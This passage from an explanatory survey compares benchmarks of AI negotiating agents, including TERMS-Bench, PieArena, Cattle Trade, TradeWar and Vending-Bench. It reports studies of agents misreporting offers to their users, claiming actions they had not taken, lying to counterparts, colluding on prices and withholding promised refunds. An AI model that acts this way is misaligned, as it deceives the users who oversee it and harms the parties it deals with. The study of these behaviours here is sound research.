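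This makes the "uncertainty" label a little misleading. An agent with the correct probabilities knows roughly what the oracle knows, so the rest of its shortfall must come from how it plays when it isn't sure. This accounts for almost all of Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall. Teaching it to read counterparts better would probably help little, but it could improve a lot by learning which offers to make under uncertainty.

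The counterpart's reservation price is the most valuable hidden information. GPT-5's score without messages rose only from 0.558 to 0.636 when its prompt explained the counterpart's formulas and gave the counterpart's family, urgency and stance. When the prompt also gave the reservation price, the score rose to 0.967. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.201 with no help and 0.182 with all of this information, although it could repeat the counterpart's type almost perfectly, so it clearly fails to use the information well.

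### The version with Amazon prices

Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 of the models on cases built from the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The agent sees the product's description, usual price and past price range, but reservation prices stay hidden. The models ranked much as they had in the main test, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Leaving out GPT-4o-mini, which was far behind in both tests, lowers the correlation only to 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 came first again, with a score of 0.710. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each lost about ten points, and GLM-5.1 fell from second place to fifth.

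The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the main test's invented prices. It could still depend on the counterpart, which follows the same formulas in both versions. These formulas are less realistic with Amazon prices because they measure an offer's generosity against the whole permitted price range, which is typically about $1,700 wide, while the zone of possible agreement is about $29 wide. If a seller has a 50% chance of accepting an offer at its floor, offering $29 more, the entire zone, raises that chance to only about 53%. A seller of real goods would care much more about the extra $29. In the main test, offering the whole of a typical zone would raise the chance to about 81%.

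### What an agent can learn from the simulator

A fixed program makes scores comparable, but an agent can also learn how the program behaves. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this learning can raise scores, using GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 read records of GPT-5's practice negotiations and rewrote GPT-5's strategy instructions. On 1,800 new cases, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, closing 38% of the gap to the oracle. The scale also gives credit for ending no-deal cases properly.

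Zhang and colleagues take the remaining 62% as a sign that better prompts alone can't solve the benchmark. That seems right, but the gain is about as large as the gap between first and tenth place among the 13 models, so the ranking could easily change if each company tuned its own prompt. The new instructions also include lessons about this program, such as that many negotiations end within two rounds. All the new cases used the same program, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement would carry over to a different counterpart. An evaluator could find out by keeping some families out of the practice cases.

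The formulas also reward tactics that people might not tolerate, so the best strategy against the program is a poor guide to bargaining with people. Suppose the office discovers the provider's $60 floor and offers $60 in every round. A neutral provider with urgency of 0.5 has a 30% chance of accepting in the first round, 92% by the fifth and over 99% by the tenth, although it gains nothing from the deal. This explains how GPT-5 could take nearly all the surplus once it knew the reservation price. A human salesperson might walk away out of annoyance, or hold out on the assumption that a buyer who keeps repeating an offer must really want the contract.

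TERMS-Bench does not test other skills, such as persuasion and trading one issue for another. It can support the claim that one model opens, concedes and accepts more profitably than another against a consistent opponent. Zhang and colleagues name studies with people and negotiations over several issues as the next steps.

### Comparing agents with an equilibrium

An oracle of this kind needs a counterpart that follows fixed rules. When both sides can adapt, each side's best move depends on what the other will do. Negotiators can then be judged against an equilibrium from game theory, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses this approach to judge nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between models.

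In their scenario, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. The buyer's offers may reveal something about demand, so the reference is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires the parties to update their beliefs consistently with what they observe. The prompts give the agents the payoff formulas and the probabilities of different levels of demand, but no instructions on what to offer or how to update their beliefs.

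The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and created 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus, before subtracting losses from delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Deals in the scenario lose value with every round, and delay removed between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. Liang and Xu describe this loss of value as a stress test, since software can exchange offers in seconds and another round may lose very little in practice. Extra rounds did not indicate weak play, as the strongest models averaged 3.25 rounds and created 98.9% of the surplus, while the weakest averaged 2.75 and created 91.0%.

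TERMS-Bench, by contrast, attaches no cost to extra rounds except in a variant with a running cash balance. This favours patient models. When selling and making the first offer, GLM-5.1 took an average of 5.0 rounds and Doubao took 2.1. Based on their shares of the surplus in those cases, each extra round would have to cost roughly a tenth of the deal's value before Doubao's speed made up for its lower prices. The ranking of these two models therefore holds for most purchases, but an evaluator who cares about speed should set a cost per round before the test.

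How the parties split the surplus depended heavily on how patient the prompt told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. The split also depended on the model's provider. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The more capable agent doesn't always get the better deal, although Anthropic's experiment with its employees might suggest that it does. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to models from other providers.

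The equilibrium strategy is best against an opponent who also follows it, but a model may do better by departing from it when its opponent is hesitant or overgenerous. Accepting a contract that loses money when refusing costs nothing is a mistake against any opponent. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost checks that a company would normally impose on such an agent. For the weaker models, they recommend an automatic profit check before any contract becomes binding.

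## Testing negotiators against other models and against people

Arguments and bluffs have no effect on a counterpart that follows formulas, but they could influence the internet provider's real representative, who may be a person or another company's agent. PieArena, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, therefore has language models negotiate with opponents that respond to what they say, in scenarios adapted from business-school courses.

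### Three kinds of opponent

PieArena pairs negotiators in three ways. Negotiations between a model and a copy of itself measure how much value the two create together, but not how well the model defends its client's interests, because one copy can only get a larger share if the other gets a smaller one. Negotiations between different models show which gets the larger share. Negotiations with people provide a human baseline for both measures.

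Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Of these, 232 responded reliably. In the property sale with incompatible demands, 149 walked away in all six runs. Only 20 then passed a job-offer test, which required both sides to record identical terms, obey the rules and beat their alternatives in all six runs. The researchers removed unstable models and near-duplicates, added new releases and ended up with 13. These models produced most of the more than 25,000 transcripts, and business students took part in another 167 sessions.

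In 23 of those sessions, students negotiated a job offer with each other and created an average of 87.4% of the greatest possible surplus. In the same scenario, two copies of GPT-5 created 96.0% and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash created 75.4%. Three models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a harness that makes the model summarize what the other side seems to want and plan its next move before each message. With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students. But the comparison uses averages that leave out failed negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a valid deal in all 20 runs without the harness and in only 12 with it. The harness raised the published averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 by about 11 points each, but if failures count as zero, it lowered Gemini's average from 75% to 52% and Grok-3's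 from 81% to 72%.

### Turning shares into a ranking

To rank the 13 models, Zhu and colleagues had each one negotiate with every other in three scenarios: the price of a contractor's job, a job offer with several issues, and a license for an invention that needs regulatory approval. Each pair met 12 times per scenario, with six negotiations in each assignment of roles, and each model spoke first in half of them. A formula then estimates each model's skill from its shares of the surplus:

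expected share of model A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

d = skill of A − skill of B + order effect + role effect

Only the differences between models' skill values matter, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's is set to zero as a reference. GPT-5 has a skill of 0.22, and ERNIE 4.5, the lowest-ranked model, has −0.36. If skill alone determined the split, GPT-5 would get 64% of the surplus when negotiating with ERNIE 4.5.

The order effect corrects for who speaks first. Between equally skilled models, the first speaker would get about 47% of the surplus. The role effect corrects for one side of a scenario being easier, and it can be large. In the contractor scenario, equally skilled models would split the surplus 62 to 38 in favor of one role. Swapping roles there changes a model's expected share almost as much as replacing the weakest model with the strongest.

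Actual shares vary around the expected share, and the formula estimates how much they vary separately for each scenario. It uses a beta distribution, which keeps every share between 0 and 1. Shares vary about twice as much in the job scenario as in the contractor scenario, so a large share in the job scenario is weaker evidence of skill.

The usual alternative is Elo, the rating system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, and recent games count more. This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a model doesn't change between negotiations. PieArena's formula is fitted to all the negotiations at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. The fit also produces margins of error.

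Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on negotiations that they had not used to fit it. Its predicted shares were off by an average of 13.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for Elo. Without the order and role effects the error was 15.9 points, so these effects account for about two thirds of the improvement over Elo. Even the full formula predicts the outcome of a single negotiation poorly.

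### What one ranking hides

The overall ranking combines scenarios in which the models do very differently. These are the ranks of six of the 13 models without the planning harness, along with the surplus each created with a copy of itself:

| Model | Overall | Contractor's price | Job offer | License | Surplus created with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 96.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 84.2% |
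| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 80.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 81.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model at negotiating a job offer but among the worst at haggling over a price. Its overall rank is low partly because the job scenario is noisy, so it counts for less. The models ranked third to ninth overall also have heavily overlapping margins of error.

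The ranking measures only each model's share of the value, so it doesn't reward creating more of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash came fourth overall although it created the least value when negotiating with a copy of itself. Failed negotiations have no share, so the formula can't penalize ERNIE 4.5 for reaching a valid deal only 79% of the time.

The ranking also doesn't show whether a model understands its own deal. Grok-3 came fifth, but it calculated its own payoff correctly in only 15% of its deals with several issues, while GPT-5.2 was always right. If the office's assistant had Grok-3's weakness, it might negotiate good terms but tell the manager the wrong total.

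### GPT-5 against business students

In the last class of a negotiation course, each student tried to sell a small property to GPT-5. The surplus was $200,000, and neither side knew the other's limit. Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analyzed 68 of these, chosen so that GPT-5 used the planning harness in half and spoke first in half. On average, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus and the students got the rest. The planning harness made no significant difference.

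Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 outperformed trained students. But GPT-5 always played the buyer and the students always played the seller, so GPT-5's larger share could come from its skill, an easier role or both. In the contractor scenario, which is also about a single price, the role effect would be enough to produce a 62 to 38 split between equally skilled negotiators. This doesn't show that the buyer had the easier role in the property sale, and other tests don't help settle the question because the easier role differs from test to test.

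A simple control would be to have GPT-5 negotiate the property sale with itself. If the buyer still got about 60%, the result against the students would be weak evidence of skill. Having half the students play the buyer would be even better, because a role may be easier for a model than for a person.

The second comparison avoids this problem. After the course, 55 students negotiated a seven-issue job offer with GPT-5 as a take-home assignment, with the recruiter and candidate roles and the first speaker randomly assigned. The students had just had a lesson on trading one issue for another, and GPT-5 always used the planning harness. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students got 53.8% of the surplus.

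The students' share does not differ significantly from an even split, but this is weak evidence that people and GPT-5 negotiate equally well. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the students could have been somewhat worse than GPT-5 or a good deal better. Zhu and colleagues claim only that there is no evidence of a medium or larger difference. Students working at home could also have asked another model for advice.

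Besides covering different issues, the two studies differed in how they assigned roles, how the students had prepared and where they negotiated. They therefore don't show that people do worse than the model when negotiating over price but about as well when negotiating over several issues. The model was GPT-5 from August 2025, so the results also don't show how students would do against the models of late 2026.

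### Lies and larger shares

The office's assistant might get a lower price by telling the provider that a competitor has offered $70, when the best alternative is $100. A score based on surplus would reward this lie, so PieArena also counts lies.

An LLM judge, GPT-5, reads each transcript along with both sides' private instructions. It counts a lie when a negotiator invents a fact, such as an order from a boss who doesn't exist, or misstates its own limits or the rules. Vague claims such as "budget is tight" and arithmetic mistakes don't count. The lie rate is the number of lies divided by the number of messages.

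Zhu and colleagues chose this judge from eight models by comparing their lie counts with those of two people on 96 transcripts. GPT-5's counts correlated best with the people's average, at 0.755, compared with 0.247 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two people's counts correlated at 0.64, so even people disagree about what is a lie. A high correlation doesn't show that the counts are accurate, because a judge that found twice as many lies as people did could still rank the transcripts correctly. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than their exact rates. That order hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues left out judges from the same company as the model being judged.

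Without the planning harness, Gemini 3 Pro produced the most lies per 100 messages (about 40), followed by GPT-5.2 (34), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (32) and Grok-4 (11). The rates depend heavily on the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 50 lies per 100 messages when negotiating only price and 23 when negotiating several issues, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about twice as high with several issues as with price alone.

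Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. In 3,270 deals with several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share 3.2 percentage points larger, after controlling for which models were negotiating. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 differ by only about 0.3 lies per message, which would correspond to less than one percentage point. The lies may not have caused the gain, since a negotiator that takes a harder line could both lie more and concede less.

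Every negotiation in PieArena is also a one-off, so a negotiator who lies never has to deal with the same party again. An evaluator who wants to know whether lying benefits a client with regular suppliers would need repeated negotiations in which the other side can discover the lie.

### Language models against other programs

A contest among language models can't show whether a language model is the right tool for negotiating. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) investigates this using a simulated freight market with nine negotiating programs that aren't language models. Some follow hand-written rules, some search for or calculate the offer with the best expected result, and others learned from examples or by trial and error.

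Every shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then gives each shipper at most one carrier, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival. In the balanced market, all nine programs play on both sides. In the other two markets, one side has only seven, and the missing pair rotates through all 36 possibilities. These are the results for three of the programs as carriers:

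| Program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by trial and error | 62% hired, $90 | 84% hired, $142 | 16% hired, $41 |
| Calculates the best offer | 79% hired, $80 | 87% hired, $79 | 76% hired, $75 |
| Hand-written rules | 93% hired, −$46 | 93% hired, −$19 | 94% hired, −$62 |

The dollar amounts are average margins over the route's reference price, counting zero when a carrier isn't hired. The program that learned by trial and error had practiced only in isolated negotiations, with no rival carriers. It did best of all nine when carriers were scarce, but usually lost the job when shippers had plenty of choice. Testing in only one market would not have revealed this difference. The rule-based program was hired most often because it undercharged.

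De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then added nine language models and compared them with the two strongest programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. A simple program had also often beaten language models in the six-party games.

However, the nine models were small by current standards, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and ran on a single workstation. One of the largest, DeepSeek-R1 70B, was matched in only 2.5% of cases because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on that machine. Llama 3.3 70B made the highest average profit of all the shippers, but the margin wasn't significant. The tournament is a good reason to include ordinary programs in any test of price bargaining, but it can't show how the strongest language models would compare with them.

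### When the user is present

In most negotiation tests, the agent gets its client's wishes in the prompt and then works alone. A real assistant can ask its client questions or get approval before signing. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested the effect of this contact in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games. Each of eight models negotiated against itself. In half of the runs, one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave instructions at the start, answered questions and had to approve the deal.

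Agents with a user got 13.7% higher payoffs on average. They made smaller concessions and held out longer, averaging 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. The gains were largest in simple games about a price or how to divide $100. There was no significant gain in two games about dividing several kinds of item.

Pan and colleagues also looked for what they call misaligned behavior, such as misreporting an offer to the user, claiming to have done something that the agent hadn't done, or putting false time pressure on either party. To separate the user's presence from the user's advice, they added runs in which the user gave no advice, or gave it only at the start:

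| User | Change in payoff | Runs with misaligned behavior toward the user | Toward the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | none (reference) | not possible | 2.6% |
| Always leaves the decision to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The higher payoffs came from what the user said, while much of the bad behavior appeared even with a user who said nothing useful. The 14.3% rate has no baseline, because an agent with no user has nobody to mislead. It also depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, which misled or pressured its user in 50% of runs, while the other seven models averaged about 9%. The change in how agents treated the counterpart is the fairer comparison, though longer negotiations explain about a third of it.

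In a smaller experiment with four models, removing the approval step lowered misaligned behavior toward the user from 13.4% to 4.3% and hardly changed the gain in payoff. This doesn't mean that users should give up approval. Agents most often mislead the user in the report they write when asking for approval, so a grader should compare that report with the actual offers.

Misaligned behavior had almost no correlation with an agent's payoff, so payoffs alone would not reveal it. In PieArena, lying was associated with slightly larger shares, but the two studies count different behaviors. PieArena's lies include bluffs about limits and alternatives, which can plausibly move a price, while many of the behaviors that Pan and colleagues count look more like mistakes. Their judge agreed fairly well with a human reader, but that reader was one of the researchers and checked only 20 negotiations.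 They also simulated the users, and a real manager might give worse advice or notice more.

### How much the opponents matter

Zhu and colleagues argue that live opponents make a benchmark hard to saturate or game, because the opponents get stronger as models improve and there is no fixed answer key. They are right about shares, since two negotiators' shares always add up to 100% and the models can never all reach the top of the scale. But the surplus that a model creates with a copy of itself has a ceiling, and GPT-5 has almost reached it.

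Scoring models against each other avoids saturation, but the scores can't show by themselves whether models are improving overall. If every model became twice as good at bargaining, the average share would still be 50%. To compare results from different years, an evaluator has to keep some old opponents in the pool unchanged. A fixed program like the one in TERMS-Bench can also serve as a reference.

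The choice of opponents can even reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A gets 70% of the surplus from soft opponents and 45% from tough ones, while agent B gets 60% and 52%. In a pool with three soft opponents for every tough one, A averages 64% and B 58%. With three tough opponents for every soft one, B leads 54% to 51%. PieArena's formula gives each model a single skill value, so it can't represent an agent that is especially good against one kind of opponent.

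PieArena's pool is far from a random sample. Eight of the 13 models come from OpenAI and xAI, so an agent that bargains well against those companies' models has an advantage. The screening also removed most of the unreliable models, which an assistant in real use may well have to negotiate with.

Live opponents don't prevent gaming either. In a long-running competition for negotiation programs, a strategy called MiCRO, which neither learns nor tries to model its opponent, outperformed the strongest entries from four different years. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues explain that it did so by exploiting regularities in the scenarios. PieArena's payoffs are fixed and its code and data are public, so a model trained on them could learn the other side's reservation price.

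An evaluator can reduce these problems by drawing new private limits for each negotiation and publishing each model's share against every opponent. Refitting the ranking without one company's models at a time would show how much it depends on each company. A buyer could also weight opponents by how often its assistant is likely to meet them. For the office, those might be mostly the provider's agent and a few human salespeople.

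## Testing strategic decisions in long games and simulated economies

Most of the negotiations described so far end once the parties sign or walk away. But the office will need an internet provider again next year, and the same budget has to cover furniture, cleaning and software, so overpaying for one contract leaves less money for the others. A supplier that catches the assistant in a bluff may trust it less afterwards, and some purchases pay off only months later. Long games and simulated businesses include these pressures, so they can reveal an agent that does well in each negotiation but still runs out of money.

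### Cattle Trade

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a 1985 card game for language models. The version tested has four players and ten kinds of animal, with four cards of each. Only complete sets of four score. A player's final score is the total value of its sets multiplied by the number of sets, so a set of horses alone scores 1,000, while horses and donkeys together score (1,000 + 500) × 2 = 3,000. The value of a card therefore depends on which sets a player can still complete.

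Each player starts with 90 coins in money cards of fixed value, including two worth zero. On its turn, a player can auction a new animal card, then either sell it to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount of the bid. A high bid may give the auctioneer money for later rounds, but a low bid lets the auctioneer keep the card cheaply.

Instead of holding an auction, the player can challenge a rival who owns the same kind of animal by placing money cards face down. The rival sees how many cards there are but not their value. It can accept the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer. If it counters, the players swap the money, and the higher offer wins the animal. An offer of two zero cards gets the animal for nothing if the rival accepts, but loses to a counter-offer of 10 coins. The players cannot talk, so they can bluff only with cards. A game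 lasts 50 to 60 turns.

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs. Among the programs, TrackerAgent records every public event, estimates how much money its rivals have and bids just above that. SetRaceAgent pursues complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. The ratings below come from 98 of the games and use TrueSkill, which is similar to Elo but also estimates each rating's uncertainty.

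| Player | Rating | Points per coin spent | Auctions in which it bid more than it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 0% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 | 1.46 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 0.43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 0.49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 0.47% |
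| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 1.20% |

The order of the top-rated players is uncertain, but TrackerAgent rated higher than six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent higher than five. In the 168 games where one model faced three programs, Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%. The other four models in those games won between 0% and 14.3%, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

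Points per coin correlated with rank more strongly than total spending did, but this is partly circular because points per coin includes the final score. The timing of bids is better evidence. Early in the game, Gemini 3 Flash's bids averaged about a quarter of the value of the animal's full set. Late in the game, when one card could complete a set and raise the multiplier, they averaged two and a half times that value. TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent also bid much more late in the game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which finished last, bid about twice the set's value throughout. DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano also raised their bids late but finished in the lower half, so timing alone did not ensure a high rank.

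The clearest mistake was bidding more money than the player had, which reveals its wealth to everyone and restarts the auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also challenged rivals after it had run out of money. In one game it tried to win a goose with no money cards and lost to a counter-offer of 10 coins.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek v3.2 made a mistake when it once raised its own bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. It may have mistaken its own bid for a rival's. But an auction ends only when everyone passes in the same round, and TrackerAgent also raised its own bids. Such raises made up 59% of its bids, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished second to last. Müller and Müller therefore don't treat raising one's own bid as an error in itself.

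TrackerAgent also has a memory advantage. It keeps an exact record of public events, while a model gets roughly the last ten events and its own notes, limited to about 300 tokens. Adding TrackerAgent's record to the models' prompts would show how much of the gap comes from forgetting and how much from poor decisions.

### Trades that benefit both sides

In a Cattle Trade challenge, one player gets an animal only if another loses it. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) uses an economy in which trade can benefit everyone, adapted from the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Each player owns converters that turn certain resources into more valuable ones, but lacks some of the inputs. If one player has spare food and another has spare industry, a swap lets both produce more. After trading and production, players make sealed bids for colonies and technologies that can produce more in later turns.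 They pay in ships, which they can also trade. A player's score is the value of their holdings at the end.

When the same model controlled every player, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Feng and colleagues also ran 20 games with mixed models, in which the stronger models generally stayed competitive. From the transcripts, they describe three weaknesses:

- Agents bargained passively. One held a scarce resource that several players wanted, and accepted the first reasonable offer without asking for more.
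- They invested too little. Each turn's decisions looked sensible, but an agent that saved its resources early had few productive assets later.
- They paid too much for ships. GPT-4o-mini gave industry with a listed value of 3 for a ship with a listed value of 1.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each weakness is. The ship trade may not be a mistake, because a ship that wins a productive colony early could be worth far more than its listed value. It would be fairer to judge the trade by estimating what one more ship could have won in the next auction.

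### From agreement to outcome

A trade in SidConArena takes effect once both players accept it, but a real supplier might sign a contract and then fail to deliver, or deliver something that turns out to be of little use. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tests whether agents can make agreements that work in practice. In each five-year game, six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's imports in the first quarter of every year.

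The software first converts a signed agreement into exact terms, such as the product, the direction of trade and the size of the change. It rejects impossible terms, such as those that rely on a trade route that doesn't exist. It then calculates how much each country can deliver. If an exporter can supply 100 units but has promised 80 to one partner and 70 to another with equal priority, the partners get about 53 and 47 units. Finally, it applies the trade's effects to each country's economy. The Economic Health Index, scored from 0 to 100, weights GDP growth and the trade balance at 20% each, and unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets at 15% each.

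In one example, a manufacturing country, C, wanted to sell more vehicles to country B and was about 18% short of its export target. B rejected C's request for a larger share of the vehicle market, and at the end of the year C was still 17% short. In a later game with similar pressures, C made a smaller request, asking B to increase C's share of its machinery imports by about 6.5 percentage points and slightly reduce its tariff. Both countries signed, and the software validated and applied the terms. By the end of the year, C's shortfall in machinery exports had fallen from 22% to 9%, and its index had risen from about 58 to 62.

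In another example, two countries agreed on broad access to a machinery market. The deal counted as an agreement, but the exporter's shortfall fell only from 24% to 21%, because terms this vague either fail the software's checks or barely change trade.

An agent with an ordinary prompt reached agreement 75% of the time and had an average final index of 57.1. TACTIC, an agent that Kong and colleagues built with memory and planning, reached agreement 85% of the time and averaged 68.8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their examples support this for individual agreements, but their five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate as by the index. Adding an agent that accepts almost any deal would test the claim better. They also acknowledge that different weights in the index could change the ranking.

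### Measuring memory and negotiation together

When an agent deals with the same parties repeatedly, an evaluator can compare its results with and without memory, as in the earlier memory tests, to see whether memory makes it a better negotiator.

TERMS-Bench has a chained mode that allows this comparison. Zhang and colleagues give an agent $100 and a series of 50 negotiations with five suppliers, so it meets each supplier about ten times. After each negotiation, its cash changes as follows:

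new cash = old cash + profit − ($8 + $1 × number of rounds)

A three-round negotiation therefore costs $11, which the agent has to earn back to break even. If its cash falls below zero, it is bankrupt and the session ends. Each supplier behaves in broadly the same way from one visit to the next. The prompt includes the agent's earlier deals with that supplier and its last estimate of the supplier's hidden characteristics, so a wrong estimate can also affect later negotiations.

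Zhang and colleagues define the value of memory as:

memory premium = average final cash with the summaries of past deals − average final cash without them

Both conditions use the same suppliers and seeds. If an agent ended with $400 when given the summaries and $350 without them, its memory premium would be $50. Measuring this doubles the number of runs, and Zhang and colleagues have not published results for it. The premium would measure only part of memory. The harness decides what to store and puts it in the prompt, so the premium could show whether an agent uses its past deals well, but not whether it would have recorded the right facts itself.

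The published balances come only from runs with the summaries. Five of the seven models avoided bankruptcy in all four sessions and finished with average balances between $380 and $443. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt once, and GPT-4o-mini averaged $21 and went bankrupt twice. The order of the top five is uncertain, because GLM-5.1 in first place finished only $63 ahead of GPT-5.5 in fifth, and the standard error of each average is more than $55. Bankruptcy also depends on the settings, since no agent went bankrupt in an earlier version with $50,000 in starting cash and no operating costs.

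TradeWar includes the comparison missing here. Kong and colleagues ran TACTIC through 20 consecutive games with three seeds, either keeping what it had learned or starting afresh each game. Both versions averaged about 58 in the first three games. In the last three, TACTIC averaged 73.2 with its memory and 65.2 without it. The 8-point difference is a reasonable estimate of what memory contributed. The full 15-point rise would overstate that contribution, because the version without memory also improved by about 7 points, although it could not have learned from earlier games. The later games may have been easier. Both versions also faced the same opponent throughout, so some of what TACTIC learned may not help against others.

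In *E-Commerce Bench*, agents run online stores for a simulated year and must decide for themselves what to remember. They can keep up to 20 notes, while the harness deletes old text as the context window fills. A good agent might note the price a supplier accepted in March and start negotiating from that price in June. But when agents went back to an honest supplier for something they had bought there before, which happened 8,647 times, most models (16 of 18) showed no clear sign of getting lower prices over time. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, from the benchmark's own developers, improved the most. A flat price doesn't prove that an agent forgot, because the first price may already have been close to the supplier's minimum. Comparing each price with that minimum would show whether it could have gone lower, and a run without notes would show whether the notes helped.

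### Vending-Bench

The company Andon Labs tests agents with a simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a year, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund requests. The score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the starting balance as $500. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

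In early 2026, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several agents sell in the same area and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a summer 2026 test against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because rivals' prices affect an agent's sales in the competitive version.

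The balance does not show how an agent earned its money. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, writes that in the summer test GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks and then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never paid it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a competitor. The office's assistant might try the same bluff on the internet provider.

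A model can score lower than another but behave better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 but was better aligned than other recent Claude models. The test's instructions emphasise profit, so the results may not show how these models behave when a client also asks them to be honest.

Language models also play the suppliers in Vending-Bench. *E-Commerce Bench* argues that such suppliers respond unpredictably and that agents can manipulate them. Its own suppliers follow fixed rules, like the counterparts in TERMS-Bench.

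### Choosing what to score

A final score is the natural measure when the client cares about the total, such as the money left at the end of a year. But in a game of chance, scores can vary so much that a few games are not enough to judge a model. In Cattle Trade, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points, with a standard deviation of 4,026. A final score also doesn't show whether a model's skills are uneven. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made only an average profit.

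Win rate is less sensitive to a few huge scores, but it doesn't reflect the size of a win or loss and depends on the opponents. TrackerAgent won 53.6% of its Cattle Trade games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 44.9%, although Gemini had the higher median score. Contests between models produce win rates or ratings, as on Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform for games including chess and poker. Luck can decide many poker hands, so a reliable comparison requires far more hands of poker than games of chess.

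Measures from the log of moves can explain a result, but doing well on one of them doesn't mean playing well. Müller and Müller measure how little a player overpays when it wins a challenge after a counter-offer:

tightness = (losing offer + 10) / winning offer

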